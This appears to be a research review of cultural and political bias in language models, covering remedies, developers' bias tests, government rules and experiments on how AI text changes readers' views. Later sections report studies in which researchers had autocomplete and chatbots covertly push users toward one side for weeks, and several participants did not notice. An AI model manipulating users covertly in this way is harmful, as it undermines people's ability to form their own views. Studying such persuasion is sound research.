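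Post-training can also hide a skew that is easy to bring back. In the experiments with two groups' answers, some models learned Republican answers first and Democratic ones later. When the researchers halved the effect of the later stage, 59% of these models' Democratic answers became Republican, compared with 1% in models trained on Democratic answers throughout. Before this change, the two kinds of model could have had the same agreement score. Companies that fine-tune an open model for their own product could similarly undo part of its post-training, even if their data have nothing to do with politics.

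Standard bias tests may not reveal such a change. The researchers ran three on their models, and the results did not consistently follow the shifts between the two groups' opinions. To find out how a training stage changed a model's answers about divorce or empire, a developer has to ask the model about those subjects before and after that stage. Outsiders can do the same only when a developer releases the intermediate versions, as the Allen Institute does for Olmo.

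## Attempts to reduce the skew

The simplest remedy is country prompting, which means telling a model which country to answer for. Tao and colleagues found that OpenAI's models resembled English-speaking countries and Protestant Europe, and also tested prompts to answer as an average person from a named country. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* reports that this brought the later GPT models closer to survey answers for 71 to 81% of countries. The figure dates from the GPT-4 generation and doesn't measure how much the answers improved.

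### Telling the model which country to answer for

Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, tested newer models on 101 World Values Survey (WVS) questions in 13 language-country pairs. They asked each question in the local language in four ways. One version named no country. For Egypt, the other three each added "I am from Egypt", "Answer as if you are from Egypt" or "How do you think someone from Egypt would answer?"

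They measured whether each version brought the model closer to the people surveyed:

gain = distance of the default answer from people's answers − distance of the prompted answer from people's answers

The default is the model's answer in English with no country named. Distances run from 0 to 1, so a gain of 0.05 means the prompt moved the answer 0.05 closer.

| Model | Local language only | "I am from..." | "Answer as if..." | "How would someone from..." |
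|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −0.005 | 0.007 | 0.031 | 0.073 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.010 | 0.018 | 0.019 | 0.019 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.012 | 0.038 | 0.059 | 0.075 |
| Qwen3-235B | −0.034 | −0.007 | 0.020 | 0.034 |

The best prompt reduced GPT-5.4's original distance of 0.343 by about a fifth. No prompt could have removed all of it, because the model gave only one answer per question. Claude's results were almost the same under all three country prompts. *Language and cultural prompts influence large language models' responses*, a study of mental health attitudes, also found that the effect of such prompts may depend on the model.

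The wording that worked best asks the model to estimate other people's opinions, so it doesn't change the model's own answer. If a Jordanian woman mentions her country when asking whether she should divorce, her wording is closer to "I am from Jordan", which had much less effect. Wedgwood and colleagues take no position on whether mentioning a country should have more effect. She may want local advice, or she may be asking a chatbot because she already knows what her neighbors think.

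#### Where country prompts exaggerate

Asking for an estimate helped most with Jordan for three of the four models, and also worked well for Egypt, India and China. It helped least with Britain, Canada and the United States, and made Qwen's answers for those three worse. By topic, the gains were largest for religion and small or negative for many questions about trust in institutions and democracy. Wedgwood and colleagues suggest that the models capture only roughly how each country differs from the English-speaking world, which works when the differences are large and well known.

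GPT-5.4 sometimes misjudges what people in a given country think. It estimated that Argentines and Colombians were more optimistic about science and technology than the world average, but they are less optimistic. It also estimated that Indians have far more trust in institutions than they report, and it missed the high trust that Chinese respondents report. In a 2023 study by Esin Durmus and colleagues, asking a model how someone from a particular country would answer produced stereotyped justifications.

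Stereotyping can improve a model's score for matching survey answers. If the model's default answers are much more secular than Jordanians' answers, portraying every Jordanian as devout will usually bring it closer to the survey, although this leaves out Jordanians who are not devout.

A model built for the region did not solve the problem either. When asked for an estimate, the Arabic model Jais moved slightly away from Arab respondents' answers, while all four general models moved closer. Jais has only 8 billion parameters, so this may reflect its size more than its training text.

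### Training on a group's survey answers

A developer can also train a model on the answers of the people it represents poorly. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* tested this with two small models, the Polish Bielik-11B and Alibaba's Qwen3-4B. The researchers divided WVS respondents in China, Slovakia and the United States into 63 groups by country, sex, age and education. They used Slovakia in place of Poland, which was missing from the latest wave of the survey.

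In one study, researchers picked the five groups whose answers each model reproduced worst and trained the model on those groups' most common answers to questions about politics, work, family and similar subjects. They left out all questions about religion, then tested the models on a question about how important God is in the respondent's life, answered on a scale from 1 to 10. Training took less than 15 minutes on one processor.

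Bielik's five groups were all American. The table gives the average distance between Bielik's answers and people's answers, calculated from the published figures. A distance of 0 is a perfect match.

| Groups | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Five American groups used in training | 0.342 | 0.284 |
| Twelve other American groups | 0.266 | 0.274 |
| 23 Slovak groups | 0.249 | 0.217 |
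| 23 Chinese groups | 0.173 | 0.250 |

On average, the distance fell by 16.8% for the five targeted groups and rose by 50.2% for the Chinese groups. The percentages make the trade-off look worse than it was, because the Chinese groups started from a much lower distance and still matched better than the targeted Americans after training. However, the five groups that Bielik matched worst were all American before training and all Chinese afterward.

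The training seems to have moved Bielik's answers about God up the scale for everyone. The average answer is 6.7 in the United States, 6.4 in Slovakia and 2.8 in China, so a general upward shift would improve accuracy for the first two and reduce it for the third. This shift alone could explain why Bielik improved on a subject that was not in its training. The researchers argue instead that it learned transferable American patterns, and one test question can't distinguish between the two explanations.

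Training Qwen on five Chinese groups made its match with them 13.9% worse on average, and worse for four of the five. Its match with American groups improved by 13.5%. For both models, the average change across all the groups outside the training set was not statistically significant. A developer who checked only that average would have missed Qwen's worse match with the Chinese groups.

Experiments with Democratic and Republican answers showed that further training can bring a model back to the middle when there are only two sides. With many countries, a middle position on religion would still be far from typical answers in both China and Jordan. A model that serves all these countries would have to learn when to apply each group's answers, which Bielik did not learn to do.

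### Changing the model's internal activations

Dang, Kieu and Masud (*Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models*, 2026) tried to shift the cultural values of three small open models without retraining them. They used activation steering, which alters the numbers a model computes internally while it processes text.

They began by turning ten WVS items into 600 dilemmas with two options each. In one, a company plans to replace religious holidays with elective ones, and the model has to support or oppose the plan. For half of the dilemmas, the researchers recorded the model's activations when the text ended with one option and again when it ended with the other. The average difference gave them a direction, *v*, such as from traditional to secular values. They then added this direction while the model answered new dilemmas:

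h′ = h + αv

Here h is the original activation, h′ is the altered one and α sets the strength. A negative α pushes towards traditional values instead.

The target countries were Denmark, India, Mexico and Vietnam. Combining steering with a written country profile brought all three models closer to the surveys, on average, than either method did alone. But the researchers built the profiles from each country's average World Values Survey answers, so the test partly measured whether a model could follow a description of the target answers.

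Steering also changed values it was not meant to change. The researchers placed the models on the two axes that Tao and colleagues used, from traditional to secular values and from survival to self-expression. For every point that steering moved a model along the intended axis, it moved the model 0.72 to 0.81 points along the other, depending on the model. A developer who wanted answers to reflect the importance of religion in India could therefore also make them less accepting of homosexuality. The models may have learned a real pattern, since the two axes are also correlated among real countries, at 0.474.

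Accuracy on a test of general knowledge also fell. The profile alone reduced Gemma's accuracy from 60.8% to 56.2%, and the profile plus steering reduced it to as low as 53.0%. Qwen and Llama lost between 1 and 3.4 points.

It is also uncertain how well the dilemmas measure the values in the survey. When 65 Vietnamese people answered both, their choices in the dilemmas were significantly related to their survey answers for only six of the ten items.

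### Several worldviews in one answer

The remedies so far each try to match one population. In *WorldView-Bench*, Mushtaq, Taj and colleagues (2026) instead tried to include several cultures' perspectives in the same answer. Their 175 open-ended questions include "Should artifacts taken during colonial eras be returned to their countries of origin?" and whether it is ever justifiable to sacrifice individual rights for the good of society.

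GPT-4o read each answer and sorted its references into eight classes: Western, Eastern, Islamic, South Asian, Latin American, African, Indigenous and other. The diversity score measures how evenly the references are spread:

S = −(p₁ ln p₁ + ... + p₈ ln p₈) / ln 8

Each p is one class's share of the references. The score is 0 if all references belong to one class and 1 if they are split equally among the eight classes. If 92% belong to one class and 8% to another, the score is about 0.13.

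Mushtaq and colleagues gave eight models an ordinary prompt and found an average score of 0.13 for cultural inclusiveness. They describe this as "13% culturally inclusive", but the score isn't a percentage. Instructions to consider many traditions raised the average to 0.26. The researchers then had several copies of GPT-4o each answer from the standpoint of one culture, and another copy combine the results. This system scored 0.94. The rise from 0.13 to 0.94 is therefore measured from the average of eight models to a system built only on GPT-4o, which already had the third-highest score of the eight.

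The score measures variety, not fairness, and would be the same if every reference were false or a caricature. The instructions also made a high score likely, since the Islamic agent, for example, was told to cite the Quran, the Hadith and scholars such as Al-Ghazali. An even split isn't obviously fair either. An answer about returning the Benin Bronzes to Nigeria should probably give more space to Nigerian and British views than to Latin American ones.

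Mushtaq and colleagues also count it as a success that the combined answers were mostly positive about every culture. That is harmless when the question is about festivals, but an answer about caste or the slave trade that admired every tradition involved would be a bad account of the past.

### How developers test for even-handedness

Anthropic and OpenAI use narrower tests of whether a model treats political opponents alike. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics. Each pair approaches a topic from opposite sides. For example, one request asks for help with a Democratic healthcare policy and the other with a Republican one. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded whether the two replies were similarly thorough, engaged and well supported.

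Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% for even-handedness, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%. The Claude models ran with Anthropic's standing instructions, which include directions to be even-handed, while GPT-5 and Gemini ran without standing instructions, so some of the differences may come from the instructions.

A model can treat both sides alike without telling readers about either side's weaknesses. Only 46% of Opus 4.1's replies and 35% of Sonnet 4.5's acknowledged opposing views. In 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.8 was substantially more likely than Opus 4.7 to acknowledge opposing views.

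The grades depend partly on which model assigns them. Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 agreed on 92% of reply pairs, but Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one reply sounded helpful without doing what the user had asked. The two graders differed most on Llama 4's replies.

OpenAI reports that its GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower for bias than its earlier models on its own test of 500 questions. GPT-5 graded the answers, including those from its own model family. Strongly worded liberal questions affected the answers more than strongly worded conservative ones did. OpenAI also estimates that less than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. The estimate is of little use for judging political answers, because it also counts responses to requests for things like recipes, emails and computer code.

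In *OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users' political views*, Edwards (2025) points out that OpenAI's test mostly targets conversational habits, such as amplifying a user's anger. A model could drop those habits and still leave out facts that one side finds awkward, although OpenAI does penalize one-sided coverage. OpenAI's and Anthropic's tests both focus on American politics, so neither shows how a model handles questions about Kashmir or the partition of Cyprus.

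Andrew Hall and two co-authors judged models' political slant by how the public perceived it, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business. Users overwhelmingly saw some of the most popular models as left-leaning, and a small change to the prompt produced more neutral answers that more users trusted. Trust is a reasonable goal for a company but a poor standard for answers about history, because citizens may distrust an accurate answer about their country's crimes.

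### What governments ask for

The US executive order of July 2025, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, sets two conditions for the language models that federal agencies buy. The first, "truth-seeking", requires models to answer factual questions truthfully, prioritize historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty. The second, "ideological neutrality", bars developers from deliberately building partisan judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. In December 2025, the White House budget office told agencies to put these conditions into their contracts.

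The order's demand for historical accuracy responds partly to an image generator that had changed the race or sex of the Founding Fathers and other historical figures. The rule is easy to apply to a clear factual error like that, but harder to apply to the question of how much the defense of slavery contributed to the American Revolution. The order also gives diversity, equity and inclusion as its example of ideological dogma and includes no conservative example, so its account of neutrality is open to dispute.

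The order gives companies a commercial reason to show that their models are neutral, though it doesn't regulate what a chatbot tells the public. Fortune (2025) noted that Anthropic published its even-handedness results while the administration was stepping up its campaign against "woke AI".

China's interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, apply to services offered to the public in China. They require content to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that incites subversion or harms national unity. They also call for accuracy and for steps to prevent ethnic and sex discrimination.

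A Chinese technical document from 2024 required models to refuse at least 95% of a set of forbidden questions. They could refuse no more than 5% of a separate set, which had to cover subjects such as China's political system, history and national heroes. A developer therefore couldn't comply by making its model avoid Chinese history altogether. A national standard succeeded the document in November 2025.

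Both governments ask for accuracy, but the Chinese rules also specify which values the answers must support. Those values are the state's and need not match public opinion.

### Aims that conflict

These remedies have different aims, and achieving one can mean failing at another. Prompts that name a country and training on survey answers are meant to bring a model's answers closer to the views of a particular society. WorldView-Bench rewards answers that include many views. Anthropic's paired requests test whether a model applies the same standard to everyone. A model can also decline to judge.

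A user in Nigeria might ask whether it is wrong for two men to be a couple, and a user in Turkey might ask whether the Ottoman Empire committed genocide against the Armenians.

| Aim | Answer to the moral question | Answer to the historical question | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match the user's society | Yes, as most Nigerians believe | No, people died in wartime relocations | Minorities get the majority's verdict, and official denial passes for fact |
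| Present several views | Some religious traditions condemn it, while others and many secular thinkers accept it | Most genocide scholars say yes, and the Turkish government says no | The views may appear to have equal support |
| Apply one standard everywhere | No, consenting adults may live as they choose | Yes, by the definition that applies to other genocides | Somebody has to choose the standard, and many users will reject it |
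| Decline to judge | That is for you to decide | The empire deported Armenians and great numbers died, but the label is disputed | The user gets less help, and silence can favor the side in power |

Matching a model's answers to the user's society does more harm on some questions than on others. The deportations and mass killings of Armenians are historical facts, so a model that gave different accounts of them in Ankara and Yerevan would give some users a false one. Whether to call them genocide depends on a definition, which the model can state and then apply as it would to Rwanda. Presenting the Turkish government's position is still useful if the answer explains how much evidence supports it.

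No archive can settle the moral question in the same way. A model that gives a verdict has to side either with most Nigerians or with the principle of equal rights, and no prompt or training method removes that choice. But much of a useful answer doesn't require a verdict. The model can report accurately what most Nigerians think, explain why others disagree, and warn the user that same-sex relationships are a crime in Nigeria. It should adapt the legal warning to the user's country whatever its developer decides about the verdict.

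## Whether slanted answers change what readers think

A skew in a model's answers matters more if it changes people's opinions. To test whether it does, researchers have had people read AI-written text or talk with a model, and then asked for their views. In most of these experiments, the researchers told the model which side to favor. Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026), in *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*, also tested the accounts of history a model writes by default.

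### A strike and a student protest

Shu and colleagues recruited 1,912 Americans who resembled the US population on several characteristics. Each person read about two events. One was the Seattle General Strike of February 1919, in which 65,000 workers stopped work for five days. The other was the 1968 campaign by the student groups of the Third World Liberation Front for courses on the histories and cultures of students of color, which led universities to set up ethnic studies departments.

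The researchers registered their design in advance and randomly assigned each person to one of four versions. One came from Wikipedia, and GPT-4o wrote the other three. For the default version, they told the model to act as a historian and teacher. For the liberal and conservative versions, they first gave it a set of liberal or conservative answers to survey questions. All the versions were factually accurate. After each summary, participants answered questions on related issues, such as whether strikes are appropriate and whether curricula should advance social justice. The researchers scored the answers from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal).

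| Version | Mean opinion | Difference from Wikipedia | Effect size (d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 3.47 | | |
| GPT-4o, default | 3.57 | +0.10 | 0.14 |
| GPT-4o, liberal | 3.67 | +0.21 | 0.28 |
| GPT-4o, conservative | 3.36 | −0.11 | −0.13 |

All three differences are statistically significant. The effect size, Cohen's d, is

d = (mean of one group − mean of the other) / standard deviation

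The standard deviation, which measures how much individual opinions vary, was about 0.7 points. A d of 0.14 is small. The same average difference would result if one reader in ten moved a full point to the left and the rest didn't move. If opinions follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen reader of the default summary would be more liberal than a randomly chosen reader of Wikipedia about 54% of the time.

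When Shu and colleagues looked at liberals, moderates and conservatives separately, the default summary had no significant effect on any group. Smaller groups give less precise estimates, so the study could easily have missed a real effect of 0.1 points in each. But the researchers also ran a Bayesian analysis, which compares the evidence for and against an effect, and it moderately favored no effect. The overall result for the default summary is therefore less secure than the result for the liberal summary, which moved all three groups by similar amounts (0.18 to 0.21 points). The conservative summary had a significant effect only on conservatives.

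#### Wikipedia as the comparison

Wikipedia is a sensible reference because many people would look there if they didn't ask a chatbot, but it can't be treated as neutral. The 0.1-point difference could mean that GPT-4o's account leaned left, that Wikipedia's leaned right, or that both leaned left and GPT-4o's leaned further. The experiment also had no group that read nothing, so it can't show how far any of the texts moved people from their earlier views.

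The three AI versions can be compared without Wikipedia. Readers of the default summary ended up 0.10 points from readers of the liberal one and 0.21 points from readers of the conservative one. This fits the claim that the default leaned liberal, but the distances also depend on how strongly the researchers' instructions slanted the other two.

Both events were left-wing protests, so a sympathetic account of either might push readers to the left. In further checks, Shu and colleagues found that GPT-4o also tended to frame anti-union protests and anti-Black race riots in a liberal way, but they did not test those summaries on readers.

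### Recall and beliefs about the past

*Generating the Past* (Karell, Shu and colleagues, 2025), by the same team, reports two experiments from the spring of 2024 that measured how much people learned. In the first, 193 Americans read about the Seattle strike in either a ChatGPT summary or a blog post by experts at the University of Washington. The second compared GPT-4o with Wikipedia, evidently with the same participants as the opinion study.

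In both experiments, readers of the AI summaries answered more factual questions correctly. The effect (d = 0.48) was over three times the default summary's effect on opinion. The AI texts had shorter sentences and scored better on standard readability measures. ChatGPT had an advantage in the first experiment because its instructions included the test questions and their answers. In the second, every version contained the answers, and the gap was just as large. Readers took the test immediately, so these results don't show what they would have remembered a month later.

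Karell and colleagues told half the participants in the second experiment whether a person or an AI had written the text. Readers of AI summaries scored slightly higher when they knew the source, but the difference was not significant. Labeling the text as AI-written therefore did not stop people from learning from it. A test of recall can't show whether a label makes readers more resistant to a slant.

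The liberal and conservative summaries also produced better recall than Wikipedia. A student could therefore do well on a quiz about the strike after reading a slanted account, and neither the student nor the teacher would have reason to suspect the slant.

Yakura and colleagues also used their experiment with talkie (the 1930 vintage model) and GPT-5.5 to study beliefs about morality in the past. Many people think that earlier generations were kinder and more honest, although repeated surveys have found little sign of a moral decline. Before and after each participant talked with one of the models, the researchers asked how much people 100 years ago valued being kind, honest, nice and good, and how much people today do. On a seven-point scale, the average rating for people 100 years ago fell from 5.49 to 4.66 with talkie and from 5.54 to 5.39 with GPT-5.5. Ratings for people today hardly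 changed.

The effect on the perceived gap between past and present was moderate (d = 0.56), but its cause is unclear. Participants often asked talkie about women, race and homosexuality, topics on which its answers differ most from modern ones, and they may have generalized from those answers to kindness and honesty. They also knew they were talking to a historical model. The researchers took the second measurement within minutes.

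### Suggestions that appear while people write

A model can also influence people by suggesting words as they write. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a post on whether social media is good for society. The researchers gave some of them a writing assistant set up to argue for one side. This group's posts and their answers to a later survey shifted towards that side.

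Dolan (2026), in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*, describes two further experiments by Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues, with 2,582 participants in total. In the first, 1,485 people wrote about standardized testing in education. Some received pro-testing suggestions from GPT-3.5, each about 24 words long, and could accept them by pressing the tab key. On a five-point scale, their opinions ended up nearly half a point closer to the suggested view than those of people who wrote unaided. The shift occurred even among the roughly 30% who accepted no suggestions. Reading the same arguments as a list before writing had a weaker effect.

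The second experiment measured the opinions of 1,097 people weeks before they wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. GPT-4's suggestions again moved the opinions of people who saw them towards the side the suggestions favored, while the opinions of people who wrote without suggestions did not change. Most people who saw the suggestions thought they were reasonable and balanced.

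The half-point effect is about five times that of GPT-4o's default history summaries, but the researchers had deliberately biased the suggestions. The result shows how much a company could influence opinions with a one-sided assistant, rather than the effect of an ordinary one. The participants were also writing their own arguments, and people sometimes adjust their opinions to fit what they have written.

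#### Warnings

Williams-Ceci and colleagues warned some participants about the bias beforehand and told others about it afterward, but neither reduced the shift. By contrast, *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026), an experiment with 2,144 people, found that a warning that the model was biased towards the opposing party made it less able to talk participants out of misconceptions.

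The second warning gave people a partisan reason to distrust the model, which may be why it worked, but it also made them more likely to keep a false belief. A warning that reduces trust in everything a model writes could therefore protect readers from a slanted account of a strike but also stop them from accepting a correction about a massacre.

### Advice on moral dilemmas

Early versions of ChatGPT gave contradictory moral advice. In December 2022, *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment* asked it several times whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five, and it sometimes argued for the sacrifice and sometimes against. *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl, 2025) used two of those replies in an experiment that asked 1,269 Americans whether to push a stranger off a bridge to stop a runaway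 trolley that would otherwise kill five people.

Among participants who read ChatGPT's argument for pushing, 70% judged pushing to be right, compared with 27% of those who read its argument against. When the researchers removed the arguments and left only the recommendation, the figures were 77% and 23%, which is not a significant change. Attributing the advice to a human moral advisor made no significant difference either. Krügel and colleagues suggest that people accept advice because it offers an easy way out of a hard choice. If so, training a model to give balanced reasons would not help much as long as it still gave a verdict. ChatGPT has since stopped taking sides on this dilemma.

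A Japanese experiment had a different result. Ikeda (2024), in *Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas*, had GPT-4 write advice for and against the sacrifice. The advice made no significant difference to judgments about pushing someone off a bridge, but it did change judgments about pulling a lever to divert the trolley towards one person. Among people given no advice, 22.5% approved of pushing the person and 50.5% approved of pulling the lever. Ikeda argues that decisions based on strong negative emotions are harder to influence, but this doesn't explain why the Americans changed their minds about the bridge. With about 100 people in each group, the Japanese study was very unlikely to miss an effect as large as the American one. Culture and the wording of the advice are both possible reasons for the difference.

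Ikeda also found that GPT-4's advice changed how often people preferred a male surgeon with 20 years of experience to a female surgeon with 30.

In *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (2026), about a third of participants reversed their judgment after reading an AI-written counterargument. The share was similar in the lever case (32%) and the bridge case (37%).

#### Two weeks later

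In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) had 124 people discuss 20 dilemmas with one of two versions of GPT-4o, one set up to argue from moral rules and the other from consequences. Afterward, the two groups differed strongly in how much weight they gave to rules (d = 0.90) and to consequences (d = 0.98). Two weeks later, these differences had shrunk to 0.53 and 0.73. Participants judged the same 20 dilemmas each time, so some may have repeated answers they remembered.

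In a second experiment, 274 Americans went on to rate 11 proposed policies, including mandatory vaccination and legal euthanasia, which the chatbots had not discussed. Lyu and colleagues estimate that the rule-based chatbot reduced support for the policies by making people more attached to rules. The estimate is indirect because it relies partly on the association between people's moral leanings and their policy views, and the researchers did not randomly assign those leanings.

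*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment conducted in Hong Kong, in Chinese, with a model from ByteDance's Doubao family. Fifty-three young adults rated how immoral various acts were from 1 to 9, such as a manager promoting a relative who performed poorly. For half of the acts, a chatbot then spent five minutes arguing against the participant's rating, for leniency if the rating was above 5 and for strictness if it was below.

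Among the 47 people who returned two weeks later, the average rating of the acts for which the chatbot urged leniency fell from 7.48 before the conversation to 6.98 after it and 6.81 at the follow-up. Ratings did not change significantly when the chatbot discussed neutral topics such as cats and dogs. According to the abstract, the effect grew over the two weeks, but the drop from 6.98 to 6.81 was not significant.

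High ratings also tend to fall, and low ones to rise, when people simply rate the same thing again. The neutral conversations are a weak check on this effect because the acts rated in those rounds started near the middle of the scale, at 5.58. Teng and colleagues report that further analysis ruled out this explanation.

### Ordinary conversations and repeated use

*The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (Aldahoul and Ibrahim, 2025) compared the effects of deliberate and ordinary slant on voters. Discussing a policy issue with a model that the researchers had steered moved voters 3.5 percentage points towards the model's position. Without steering, the same models had no detectable effect, and the estimate was precise enough to rule out even the smallest effect that the researchers had decided in advance would matter.

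This seems to conflict with the effect of GPT-4o's default summaries, but the subjects were very different. Most voters already have opinions about current policies, whereas few Americans know much about the Seattle strike. A short account of an unfamiliar event may supply nearly everything the reader knows about it, so its emphasis could have more influence. Testing a familiar and an obscure event in the same experiment would show whether familiarity explains the difference.

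In Yale University's *AI's hidden bias* (2026), Daniel Karell, the senior researcher on the history study, calls its effects "modest" but suggests that they could compound for people who often use chatbots to look up facts. The best test of repeated use, *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), gives some reason to doubt this. Researchers built a chatbot platform and recruited 3,160 people to use it. After four weeks of ordinary use, some participants' chatbots covertly argued against the participants' views on universal basic income for the next eight weeks, whenever the subject could come up naturally.

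Participants' opinions moved by 0.034 standard deviations. A single openly persuasive conversation moved other participants by 0.36, about ten times as much. The researchers think this is because relevant conversations rarely arise in ordinary use. That explanation would apply less to a history student who asks a chatbot about strikes, empires and revolutions every day. Nobody in these experiments read dozens of mildly slanted history answers, so it is still unknown whether such effects add up, level off or fade between answers.

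### Newer models and other readers

Most of these experiments used models that are now old. The history summaries came from GPT-4o, the writing suggestions from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the American trolley advice from ChatGPT in its first weeks. GPT-5.5 was used only as the comparison for talkie. Newer models may frame events more evenly, as OpenAI reports for political questions, or they may write more persuasively.

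The participants were mostly American, with smaller numbers from Britain, Japan and Hong Kong. Models represent the moral views of some other populations less well. One experiment, summarized in *When Stereotypes GTG* (2024), found that AI suggestions led Indian writers to describe their own festivals and foods in more generic or exotic terms, but it didn't measure whether their views changed.

It is hard to predict how readers in Ethiopia or Pakistan would respond to an assistant whose moral outlook is closer to Americans' than to their own. They might change their views more than American readers do, because they start further from the assistant's outlook, or less, because they dismiss its advice as foreign. The American results support both possibilities. The liberal history summary shifted conservatives' views about as much as liberals', while the conservative summary had no detectable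 effect on liberals.
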